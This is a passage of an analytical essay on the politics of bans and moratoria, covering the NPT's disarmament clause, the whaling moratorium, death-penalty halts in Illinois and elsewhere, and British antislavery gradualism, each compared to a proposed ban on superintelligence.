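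The ban on gene-edited babies has still mostly held. He Jiankui broke it, but around 40 countries already discouraged or prohibited heritable editing before the 2015 summit, and those laws did not depend on what a committee meant by consensus. No such laws restrict superintelligence, so a change in the wording of the demand could matter more.

The supporters of a permanent ban had also never signed the 2015 text, so they could accuse the academies of bad judgement but not of breaking a promise to them. Signatories of the Statement could accuse the Future of Life Institute of breaking a promise if it ever published a new version without public buy-in.

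## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a promise to disarm without a date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges its members to negotiate on nuclear disarmament but sets no date for achieving it. Its members include countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons and five that have kept theirs throughout. These two groups have argued over the same sentence on disarmament for more than 50 years, because they can't drop a treaty obligation by leaving it out of a later statement, as the gene-editing committees could with a condition.

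Arms controllers want governments to limit and reduce nuclear weapons through negotiated steps. Many would welcome a world without them but don't expect it soon. Abolitionists want every nuclear weapon destroyed, and think governments have already promised to do this.

### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons, and every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

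In Article VI, each member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. Members must also negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional weapons too. "At an early date" applies only to the arms race, and disarmament has no deadline.

The treaty is also very hard to amend. Any change needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so abolitionists cannot add a disarmament deadline to Article VI without the consent of the countries it would bind.

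### What the negotiators intended

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty's first drafts, which contained nothing like Article VI. The two countries wanted a simple treaty that would survive if other arms talks failed. Several non-aligned countries, especially India and Sweden, wanted the treaty tied to specific disarmament measures.

Burr writes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* that American and Soviet negotiators knew the UN General Assembly would approve the treaty only if countries without nuclear weapons supported it. American officials worried that West Germany, India and Japan would be lukewarm unless the text addressed the inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Mexico suggested a compromise in which the nuclear states would pursue negotiations "with all speed and perseverance". The final text kept the commitment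 to negotiate but omitted that phrase.

The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. According to a list printed by the IAEA, the agency that carries out the inspections, four countries voted against and 21 abstained. India abstained, and six years later it tested a nuclear device.

This history partly supports the nuclear states' reading of Article VI. Other governments asked for specific disarmament commitments and didn't get them, so it is hard to argue that the article contains them. But the promise to disarm was part of the bargain that produced the treaty, and the preamble mentions "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" as an aim, so the nuclear states can't fairly treat the promise as having no force.

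### Two readings of one sentence

The nuclear states read Article VI roughly as a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but not a promise to disarm, and many arms controllers agree. At the treaty's 1995 conference, Britain said it was fully committed to good-faith negotiations on disarmament, which "remained its ultimate goal", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

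Abolitionists reply that the nuclear-armed states have had more than 50 years, have never said what terms they would accept for disarming, and keep investing in their arsenals. At some point, they argue, this behaviour shows that these states never meant to disarm. They also think the promise was to achieve disarmament, not just to negotiate, and their best authority for this is the International Court of Justice.

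In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that threatening or using them would "generally" break the laws of war, but it could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it (United Nations, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996).

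The judges also addressed something the Assembly hadn't directly asked about. They found unanimously that there is an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. Their reasoning describes this as a duty to achieve "a precise result", which goes well beyond a duty to keep talking.

Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a campaigners' factsheet, reports this part accurately but overstates the rest. It says the court ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal", but the court's finding was about their threat and use, and it found no comprehensive ban on either.

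Defenders of the nuclear states answer that the opinion is advisory and does not order any particular country to disarm. One country also cannot conclude negotiations by itself. If the United States offered to scrap all its weapons and Russia refused, the Americans would have done their part and the weapons would still exist. I think the opinion helps the abolitionists more than their opponents admit, since a state that negotiates with no intention of finishing would fail the court's test. But the court gave no date either, so any nuclear state can say that it is still working toward disarmament.

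In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, seeking a binding ruling on the duty to disarm. In 2016 the court dismissed the three cases that had gone ahead, without deciding whether any state had broken that duty.

### The leverage given up in 1995

Article X of the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons bargaining power, because the nuclear states badly wanted the treaty to last.

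On 11 May 1995 the members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. This was one of three decisions they made, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The other two strengthened the process for reviewing the treaty every five years and set disarmament goals. The members also passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. One of the disarmament goals was a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has still not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

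If the members had extended the treaty for another 25 years, the nuclear states would have had to ask for a renewal in 2020, much as supporters of the American rider on edited embryos have to win a vote every year. But the threat to let the NPT lapse was never entirely credible. The treaty stops a country's neighbours from building the bomb, so Egypt or Indonesia would have suffered from its collapse too.

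Abolitionists have insisted ever since that extending the treaty indefinitely did not give anyone the right to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. The first draft of the 2026 review conference's final document included a sentence to that effect, but it had been removed by the fourth draft.

### The promise of 2000 and the failed conferences

Timerbaev, a former Soviet diplomat who had worked on the treaty, correctly predicted that the nuclear states' commitment to eliminate their arsenals would be the most acute issue at the 2000 review conference. There, the five states accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to completely eliminate their arsenals, along with 13 practical steps. They have not agreed to any text that comes closer to the abolitionists' reading of the treaty.

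The undertaking still had no date, and a conference document doesn't amend the treaty. The George W. Bush administration was unwilling to reaffirm it in 2005, and that year's conference ended without an agreed review. The members reaffirmed the undertaking in 2010. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that this was the last time they adopted a final document.

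The next two conferences failed for reasons that had little to do with Article VI. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours negotiated limits, reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

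In May 2026 a third conference in a row failed, after four weeks of talks. The United States insisted that the final document include a line that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. Requiring unanimity makes such deadlocks likely. Diplomats from 130 states took part in 2026, and if each state had an independent 1% chance of refusing the final text, they would all agree only 27% of the time. The three failures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be that Article VI's vagueness is destroying the treaty.

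Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the failure of the 2026 review conference on the five nuclear states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had removed or weakened by the fourth draft, including criticism of states modernising and expanding their arsenals and a call for a new treaty to limit American and Russian weapons. The American delegate said his government would have accepted that draft. Even a successful conference would therefore have given abolitionists very little.

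New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, quotes the General Assembly's president as saying that this leaves no binding limits on such arsenals for the first time since 1972.

### A treaty that says "never"

By the 2010s many governments without nuclear weapons had stopped expecting the nuclear states to act on Article VI. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons, though the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the vote to the court's 1996 opinion, because the court had found that no comprehensive ban existed and Article VI obliged states to negotiate.

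The other governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Under Article 1, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make or possess nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that joins has to destroy its weapons on an agreed timetable, and the members have set a ten-year deadline.

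No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the deadline has never applied to anyone. When the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026, 75 countries were full members and 26 more had signed but not ratified. The total of 101 is only two more than Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) counted in September 2025. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that countries under American nuclear protection, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, have not joined either.

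The ban treaty's members agree with one another far more easily than the NPT's do, because everybody who believes in deterrence is outside the treaty. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus in five days. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

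According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, opponents argue that the new treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT. Arms controllers are more ambivalent. In the Arms Control Association's speech to the review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the ban treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing. But she also told its supporters that the treaty "by itself, is not an adequate response" and had not put enough pressure on the nuclear states. She asked them to press for nearer-term goals, including a freeze on the size of the largest arsenals.

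### The American freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short appeal for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The appeal brought together arms controllers, who wanted fewer weapons, and abolitionists, who wanted none. Arms controllers could support a freeze because the build-up had to stop before the numbers could fall, and abolitionists could support it as a first step. The appeal specified what should stop but left open how far disarmament should go afterwards, much as the Statement leaves open whether or when its ban would end.

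The nuclear freeze campaign grew fast. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That year, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

The resolution had originally demanded a freeze with no end, but by then the House had added a clause under which the freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a specified period. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Dozens of members who had just supported the freeze voted for the money, so they could tell voters that they had backed both arms control and a strong defence.

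President Reagan said a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, and proposed negotiating reductions instead. Freeze supporters who wanted fewer weapons could reasonably prefer that, if the talks were serious, but abolitionists thought it looked like an excuse to keep building. The Senate rejected the freeze in October 1983, and Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Reagan the next year. The campaigners argued over whether to settle for partial measures and how far to rely on Congress, and in 1987 their organisation merged with an older peace group.

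Neither superpower adopted the freeze. The campaign probably helped push Reagan towards negotiations, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve, because Gorbachev's arrival changed so much. Arms controllers could call the result a success, but it left tens of thousands of warheads that abolitionists still wanted to eliminate.

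### Whether the vague promise was worth it

The best argument for Article VI's wording is that the NPT has 191 members, including five nuclear states, while the ban treaty has 75 members and no nuclear states. A firm deadline in 1968 would almost certainly have kept the superpowers out. Without any promise of disarmament, many of the countries whose restraint the treaty depended on would have stayed out.

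That restraint has mostly held. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT is part of the reason, as are the American protection and pressure that helped persuade several allies not to build the bomb. CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019) points out that the treaty let states make a legal commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, and gave others solid grounds for coercing any that broke that commitment.

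The nuclear states can also point to real cuts. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has a little over 12,000 now. Most of that fall came from decisions in Washington and Moscow rather than agreements at NPT conferences. The General Assembly's president expects the total to start growing again.

But the wording has also produced a grievance that has grown over time. In the 1970s a diplomat could accept that disarmament would take time. That is much harder to accept now that the five nuclear-weapon states have given an "unequivocal undertaking" to disarm and then spent heavily on new weapons. Both sides cite Article VI against each other, which suggests that the wording is part of the problem.

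The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty have probably kept their weapons mainly because they want to, and a clearer text would not have changed that. If Article VI had required disarmament by 2000 and the superpowers had somehow signed the treaty, they might well have ignored the date. Abolitionists could then have complained of a plain breach instead of an arguable one.

The grievance has also done less damage to the NPT than one might expect. Nearly all the ban treaty's members still belong to the NPT, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. It is uncertain whether the ban treaty's members will stay. After the 2026 conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear states that it was wrong to assume others would keep to the bargain if the five did not.

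### The weapons already existed

The main difference from superintelligence is that five countries already had nuclear weapons before the NPT existed. Disarmament requires them to give up those weapons, but they can keep them by delaying forever while saying that they still share the goal.

Under a ban on superintelligence, delay would instead favour people who want the ban to be permanent. They would have what they wanted from the first day, because nobody would have a superintelligence to give up, and the ban would stay in place for as long as people argued about the conditions for lifting it. Those who want superintelligence eventually, such as Soares and thezvi, would be left waiting. If the ban produced a grievance like the one over Article VI, it would probably be theirs.

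A freeze on superintelligence today would also differ from a nuclear freeze, because no superintelligence exists yet. A nuclear freeze in 1983 would have left more than 50,000 warheads in place, so abolitionists could accept it only as a beginning.

A ban could also treat every country alike, which the NPT never has. That would remove the complaint about inequality that already worried American officials in the 1960s. But governments would have to agree to the ban before anyone built a superintelligence. If one country or company already had one, and could control it, the others would be negotiating over whether the owner had to give it up and by when.

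## Whaling and the death penalty, where temporary halts became lasting ones

Governments halted commercial whaling in 1986 and agreed to review the decision by 1990, but the halt is still in force. Illinois stopped executing prisoners in 2000 because it kept sentencing innocent people to death, and it abolished the death penalty in 2011. In both cases, people who wanted a permanent ban got one with the help of others who had asked only for a pause. The whaling countries accuse their opponents of bad faith, and they have a better case for that accusation than death penalty supporters in Illinois do.

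### A catch limit of zero

The International Whaling Commission is made up of governments that have joined a 1946 treaty meant to conserve whales and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". In the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year, according to IISD's report on a Commission meeting, *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

In July 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Binding changes need three quarters of the votes cast for or against, so the proposal would have failed if two supporters had switched sides.

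The new rule appears in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. By 1990 "at the latest", members had to assess how the halt had affected whale numbers and consider changing the rule and setting different limits. The deadline applied only to this review. Members didn't have to adopt new limits, so good science was necessary for whaling but not sufficient.

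The Commission's own account, *The 'moratorium'*, gives two of the reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers for members to agree on catch limits, and members had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Some delegates held a "not yet" position. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes a British statement from 1981 that "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Spain called the 1982 proposal "just a temporary interruption of the activity". In the United States, however, supporters welcomed the vote as the end of commercial whaling.

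Morishita is a Japanese official who later chaired the Commission, so he has an interest in showing that the halt was temporary. His quotations come from the meeting records, but the speakers promised less than he suggests. Britain said only that lifting the ban "might be considered" if whaling could safely resume and whalers had satisfactory methods of killing. Better whale counts would not help meet the second condition.

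Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged formal objections, which exempted them from the decision. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept killing whales under scientific research permits.

### The scientists' method

The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits. It uses past catches and survey counts, and gives lower limits when the counts are less certain. The scientists tested it with computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases in which their data were badly wrong.

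The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reports that under the limits, whalers could take nothing from a population below 54% of its natural level, meaning its size before whaling began. The quotas would let populations climb above 70% of that level.

The committee recommended the method unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. He told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter he asked what a scientific committee was for if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with contempt".

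Hammond pointed out that members could adopt the method and still insist on settling how to kill whales humanely and how to inspect whaling fleets. He wasn't asking the Commission to lift the halt. Adopting the method would not have committed anyone to whaling, which makes the refusal harder to defend.

### More conditions

A year later the Commission accepted the method but kept the halt. According to the Commission, members had agreed that an inspection and observation scheme must be in place first. They had good reason to require one, because catch limits protect whales only if whalers obey them. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

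The negotiations on inspection lasted until 2006. Delegates argued about how many boats should carry international observers, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, who would pay, and how much whales suffered. In The Japan Times' *IWC stands by whaling ban* (2000), the deputy head of Japan's delegation accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying the talks.

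In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a compromise under which countries could whale commercially, but only in their own waters for an initial period of perhaps five years, with inspectors or observers on all boats where practical. Some governments objected to any link between the inspection scheme and ending the halt. This supports Japan's accusation, since members had said they needed the scheme before whaling could resume.

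In 2005, Japan proposed adopting an inspection scheme and lifting the halt. The proposal lost by 29 votes to 23, with 5 abstentions. At the 2006 meeting, the talks reached an impasse, and members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the halt was "no longer necessary", as Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The declaration needed only a simple majority, but lifting the halt would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so the halt stayed in place.

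The Commission's leaders tried again in 2010, proposing a ten-year deal in which the whaling countries would cut their catches and the others would tolerate the whaling that remained. IISD reports that Japan had agreed to reduce its quota from 935 whales in 2010 to 200 in 2020, and that Japan blamed the failure of the talks on a demand that it end Antarctic whaling by a set date. According to Morishita, campaigners also pressed governments to refuse the deal, arguing that it would in effect lift the moratorium.

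People who wanted fewer whales to die had reason to like this deal. But accepting it would have meant endorsing ten years of commercial whaling, and better counts or stricter inspectors could not make that acceptable to anyone who thought such whaling was wrong.

### Florianópolis and Japan's departure

In September 2018, at Florianópolis in Brazil, members of the International Whaling Commission adopted a declaration, *Resolution 2018-5*, by 40 votes to 27, with 4 abstentions. Under it, the Commission's role includes helping whales recover to "their pre-industrial levels", and members reaffirmed the importance of keeping the moratorium "in this context".

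That is a much stricter standard than the scientists' 54%. A population at 80% of its natural level would qualify for a catch limit under the method but would still fall well short of the declaration's goal. Even a full recovery might not help the whalers, because regular hunting would push the population back down. Anyone who treated recovery as a condition for whaling could therefore keep the ban forever without declaring it permanent.

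Japan put its own proposal to a vote the next day. It would have allowed catches from populations that the Scientific Committee judged healthy, and let a simple majority change the binding rules. It lost by 27 votes to 41, with 2 abstentions. According to IISD, Liberia complained about "blind adherence to what was supposed to be a temporary cessation". New Zealand replied that the Commission had set catch limits, at zero.

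That December Japan announced that it would leave. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that members had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite their legal obligation to do so "by 1990 at the latest". Japan left the following summer and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019. It promised to use the Commission's method to calculate its catch limits, and it stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

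The moratorium has survived Japan's departure. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a draft that could have led back to commercial whaling. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day. If all 89 members voted, lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes, so 23 opponents could keep it in place.

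Most of the whales that the halt protects are alive because of it. Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group EIA. That is about 1,150 a year, less than 2% of the yearly number killed in the 1960s.

### The charge of bad faith

The whaling countries complain that their opponents asked for science, received it, and then asked for something else. They also point out that the treaty's purpose includes a whaling industry, and argue that a country that thinks all commercial whaling is wrong should not have joined.

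Their opponents can answer that governments may change their minds. Britain, which denied wanting a permanent ban in 1981, now opposes all whaling except limited aboriginal subsistence whaling. British voters had no duty to keep an earlier government's preferences. The Commission's membership has also grown, from 37 countries at the 1982 meeting to 89, and both camps encouraged friendly countries to join. A reader's letter, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asked whether Hammond expected "a minority of nations intent on whaling" to dominate the Commission.

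This is a good defence of the 2018 declaration, in which members openly set out a different role for the Commission, but a weaker defence of what governments did in 1993. A government that had changed its goal could have told the scientists and saved them years of work. Instead, some governments let the scientists and the whaling countries believe that a sound method would matter more than it did.

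### Five judges with two kinds of objection

In the United States, a halt to the death penalty ended once its condition was met. In June 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the country's death penalty laws by five votes to four. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought execution was always unconstitutional. The other three judges in the majority, William Douglas, Potter Stewart and Byron White, objected to how the laws worked. Juries had so little guidance that Stewart compared being sentenced to death to being struck by lightning.

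Thirty-five states wrote new laws, many of which told juries what to consider. In 1976 the Court upheld several of them by seven votes to two. Stewart and White voted to uphold them, Brennan and Marshall dissented, and Douglas had retired. Utah executed Gary Gilmore by firing squad in January 1977, and the United States has since executed more than 1,600 people.

The 1972 majority therefore split the first time it had to decide whether anyone had met the condition set by the "not yet" judges. But nobody could fairly accuse Stewart of betrayal, because all five had published separate opinions explaining their votes. The comments that the Future of Life Institute lets signatories attach to the Statement could protect them from the same accusation.

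### The Bar Association's condition

Twenty years after Gilmore's death, many lawyers thought the new laws had not made trials fair. In February 1997 the American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, voted 280 to 119 to ask every state with the death penalty to stop executions until it had fair procedures. The association wanted competent defence lawyers, proper court review, an end to racial discrimination, and no executions of people with intellectual disabilities or people who were under 18 at the time of the crime.

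Apart from those two groups of prisoners, the association took "no position on the death penalty". A prosecutor who favoured execution and wanted reliable convictions could vote for the resolution alongside an abolitionist who thought it might save lives that year. The abolitionist could also expect the halt to last a long time, because eliminating racial discrimination from a court system is much harder than writing a rule about lawyers' qualifications.

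The Supreme Court has since banned executions of people in both protected groups. No state stopped executions simply because the association asked, but Illinois soon adopted a similar halt.

### Illinois, from a pause to abolition

Between 1977 and 2000, Illinois executed 12 people and exonerated 13 others on death row. On 31 January 2000, Governor George Ryan stopped executions until he could be sure "with moral certainty" that no innocent person would die. Ryan was a Republican who had voted for the death penalty as a legislator, so his halt appealed both to people who wanted to repair the system and to people who wanted to end it.

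Ryan appointed a commission, which made 85 recommendations in 2002. Its members also agreed that no system could guarantee that Illinois would never again sentence an innocent person to death. In January 2003, two days before he left office, he commuted the sentences of everyone on death row. Prosecutors and many victims' families were furious, partly because he had spared prisoners whose guilt was not in doubt.

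The legislature adopted some of the recommendations that year, including a requirement that police record interrogations in murder cases. The next two governors kept the halt. In January 2011 the state House voted 60 to 54 for abolition, with 60 votes being the minimum needed to pass the bill, and the Senate agreed by 32 to 25. Governor Pat Quinn had supported the death penalty for the worst crimes, but he signed the bill in March after concluding that there was "no way to design a perfect death penalty system".

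Ryan and Quinn both began by wanting executions paused and ended up wanting them stopped for good. The evidence about mistakes seems to have persuaded them, but their standard also mattered, because anyone who insists on perfection before executions resume will always oppose resuming them. Supporters of a temporary ban on superintelligence could likewise come to want a permanent one if they required proof that superintelligence could never go wrong. This is less likely for thezvi, who accepts a very low risk.

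### Halts that ended

Oklahoma's halt did not last. The state stopped executions in 2015 after using the wrong drug on one prisoner and nearly using it on another. In 2017, a bipartisan commission unanimously recommended that the halt continue until the state had made significant reforms, in areas from defence lawyers to forensic evidence. State officials mainly revised their procedures for lethal injections, and they resumed executions in October 2021. The commission wanted the whole system repaired, but officials had stopped only because of the drugs. They also had public support, since about two thirds of voters in 2016 had backed a constitutional amendment protecting the death penalty.

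A halt can also end without anyone meeting a condition. Pakistan almost entirely stopped executions in 2008. In December 2014 gunmen killed about 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Peshawar, and the government resumed executions within days. It hanged more than 300 people in 2015.

### A halt that openly leads to abolition

The United Nations General Assembly has been more direct than the Bar Association. Its resolutions ask countries to stop executions "with a view to abolishing the death penalty" (The New Indian Express, *India votes against UNGA resolution calling for global moratorium on death penalty*, 2026). Someone who wants executions to resume once trials improve can't easily support these resolutions.

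The Assembly adopted its first such resolution in 2007, by 104 votes to 54 with 29 abstentions. In the latest vote, on 13 November 2026, 133 countries voted in favour, 33 voted against and 16 abstained, according to *India votes against UN resolution on death penalty moratorium* (Singh, 2026). The United States, China, India, Japan and Iran were among those opposed. The text was still a draft, so this was probably the committee vote, which is open to every member and comes before the final vote.

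Stating the final aim has evidently not prevented support from growing. But the resolutions are not binding, and the latest one reaffirms each country's right to choose its own legal penalties. It also expresses concern about a surge in executions in 2025, so more votes in favor at the UN have not meant fewer executions everywhere.

### What the losing side could do

| | Whaling | United States, 1972–77 | Illinois, 2000–11 |
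|---|---|---|---|
| Was the technical condition met? | The catch method was ready, but members never agreed on inspections | Yes, according to the Supreme Court | Partly, and the commission thought certainty impossible |
| Did that end the dispute? | No, members disagreed about whether to allow whaling at all | It ended the halt, but not the argument over execution | No, abolition ended the halt |
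| What did the losing side do? | Kept whaling under objections or research permits, and Japan left | Brennan and Marshall kept dissenting | Tried to bring the death penalty back |

In 2018, Illinois Governor Bruce Rauner proposed restoring the death penalty for people who murdered police officers or killed several victims, if a jury found them guilty "beyond all doubt". He meant this standard to answer the old objection that innocent people might be executed, but the legislature did not take up his proposal.

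Rauner had to persuade the legislature, whereas Japan could leave on its own. Its departure did little harm to whales, and Japan has since killed fewer of them each year than it did under its research permits. A country that left a treaty on superintelligence could put everyone at risk, including the countries that stayed. Supporters of a permanent ban would therefore have more to fear from a country that felt cheated than the opponents of whaling did.

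## Antislavery and other movements that split over partial measures

British campaigners against slavery agreed in 1823 that it should end gradually. By 1832 they had two national societies, and in 1838 many of them were campaigning against the law that had supposedly abolished it. Their history and that of several later movements suggest that people who oppose the same thing but have different final goals stay together while they want the same next step. They tend to split when someone drafts a law that satisfies some of them and makes the rest wait.

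### What the slave-trade campaign left out

The first British abolitionists asked Parliament to end only the slave trade from Africa, not slavery itself. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) describes this as a deliberate tactic, because the planters' allies in Parliament would have treated an attack on slavery as an attack on property. The abolitionists also expected slavery to fade once planters could not buy new captives. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but about 700,000 people remained enslaved in the British West Indies.

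The narrow demand won votes from people who did not support emancipation, and one of them later complained. In May 1823, George Canning, the foreign secretary, reminded the Commons that opponents of the slave trade had always "studiously disclaimed" any plan to free the slaves. He had often joined in that disclaimer himself, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Canning accepted that nobody had promised to let slavery continue indefinitely, but he thought there had been an "implied pledge" to stop bringing up the cruelties of the trade. Signatories of the Statement who want a permanent ban could face a similar complaint from allies who thought they had agreed only to a temporary one.

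### Gradual abolition and its conditions

Canning was answering Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons and belonged to a new society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. Buxton wanted every child born after a certain day to be free, while the adults stayed enslaved under milder rules. He said that slavery would then burn down like a candle, and that nobody could name the year it would go out. He pointed out that New York had ended slavery this way without a single riot.

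The Commons instead adopted Canning's resolutions, which promised to prepare enslaved people for civil rights "at the earliest period that shall be compatible with" their own well-being, the safety of the colonies and a fair consideration of private property, according to Hansard. The resolutions set no date and no way to measure whether these conditions had been met, and the property condition gave slave owners a permanent reason to object.

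In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick attacked gradual abolition in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that a person's right to freedom did not depend on what it cost the planter, and that keeping people enslaved until they were fit for freedom was like keeping a patient in a plague house until he could enjoy fresh air. She predicted that delay would let public anger cool, since it is strongest when people first learn of an evil, and that a public that accepted slavery for one more month could be led to accept it for good. She thought slaveholders knew this and must have invented gradual emancipation themselves. She wanted people to stop buying West Indian sugar, and claimed that slavery would collapse if a tenth of the population did so.

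Her prediction was half right. Colonial governments did very little in the next seven years, but the public became angrier. None of the petitions that the Commons recorded in 1823 asked for immediate emancipation. In May 1830, the London society dropped "mitigation and gradual" from its name. That October in Edinburgh, about 22,000 people signed a petition for immediate emancipation and only 1,000 signed a gradualist one. Most gradualists seem to have changed their minds instead of leaving, so a coalition can replace its goal with a more demanding one and survive.

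### Two societies in one building

In 1831 the London society set up the Agency Committee, which paid lecturers to tour the country and teach that slavery was a crime before God and should end immediately. A year later the committee broke away after disputes about money, control of its publications and some posters that had angered the prime minister. It rented rooms in the London society's building, with a separate entrance.

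By then both bodies officially wanted immediate emancipation, and they soon worked together. Before the general election of December 1832 they asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and Baker reports that more than 200 who took the pledge won seats. Other events helped them a great deal. Around 60,000 enslaved people had risen in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and the colonists' brutality in putting down the revolt shocked the British public. Parliamentary reform had also abolished many seats held by the planters' allies.

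The argument over conditions continued in May 1832, when Buxton asked for a committee on ending slavery "at the earliest period compatible with the safety of all classes in the colonies" (Hansard, *Slavery in the Colonies*). Ministers wanted the committee to follow the resolutions of 1823, which would have brought back the interests of property as a condition. A friend begged Buxton to avoid a quarrel by adding the word "interest". He refused, forced a vote and lost by 136 to 90. That autumn a supporter of immediate emancipation attacked him for keeping the condition of "safety", which sounded like an excuse for the owners' convenience. Buxton replied that he meant only enough delay to organise a police force.

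### The law that divided them

The government's bill of 1833 forced abolitionists to decide what they would accept. It freed children under six but made everyone else work for their former owners, without pay, as "apprentices". The first version set the apprenticeship at 12 years and offered the owners a loan of £15 million. The loan became a grant of £20 million, or 40% of the government's spending that year, while the freed people received nothing.

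In July, according to Hansard, Buxton called the bill "neither a safe nor a satisfactory measure". He moved to shorten the apprenticeship and lost by 158 votes to 151. The Spectator reported that ministers offered a compromise the next day, of seven years for plantation workers and five for those in towns. Baker gives a maximum of six years, because apprenticeship began only in August 1834. Buxton and the other London leaders had let the bill go forward, despite their objections, so that Parliament would at least commit itself to abolition. A provincial committee censured Buxton for doing so. The London leaders had also spent weeks persuading provincial delegates to tolerate compensation.

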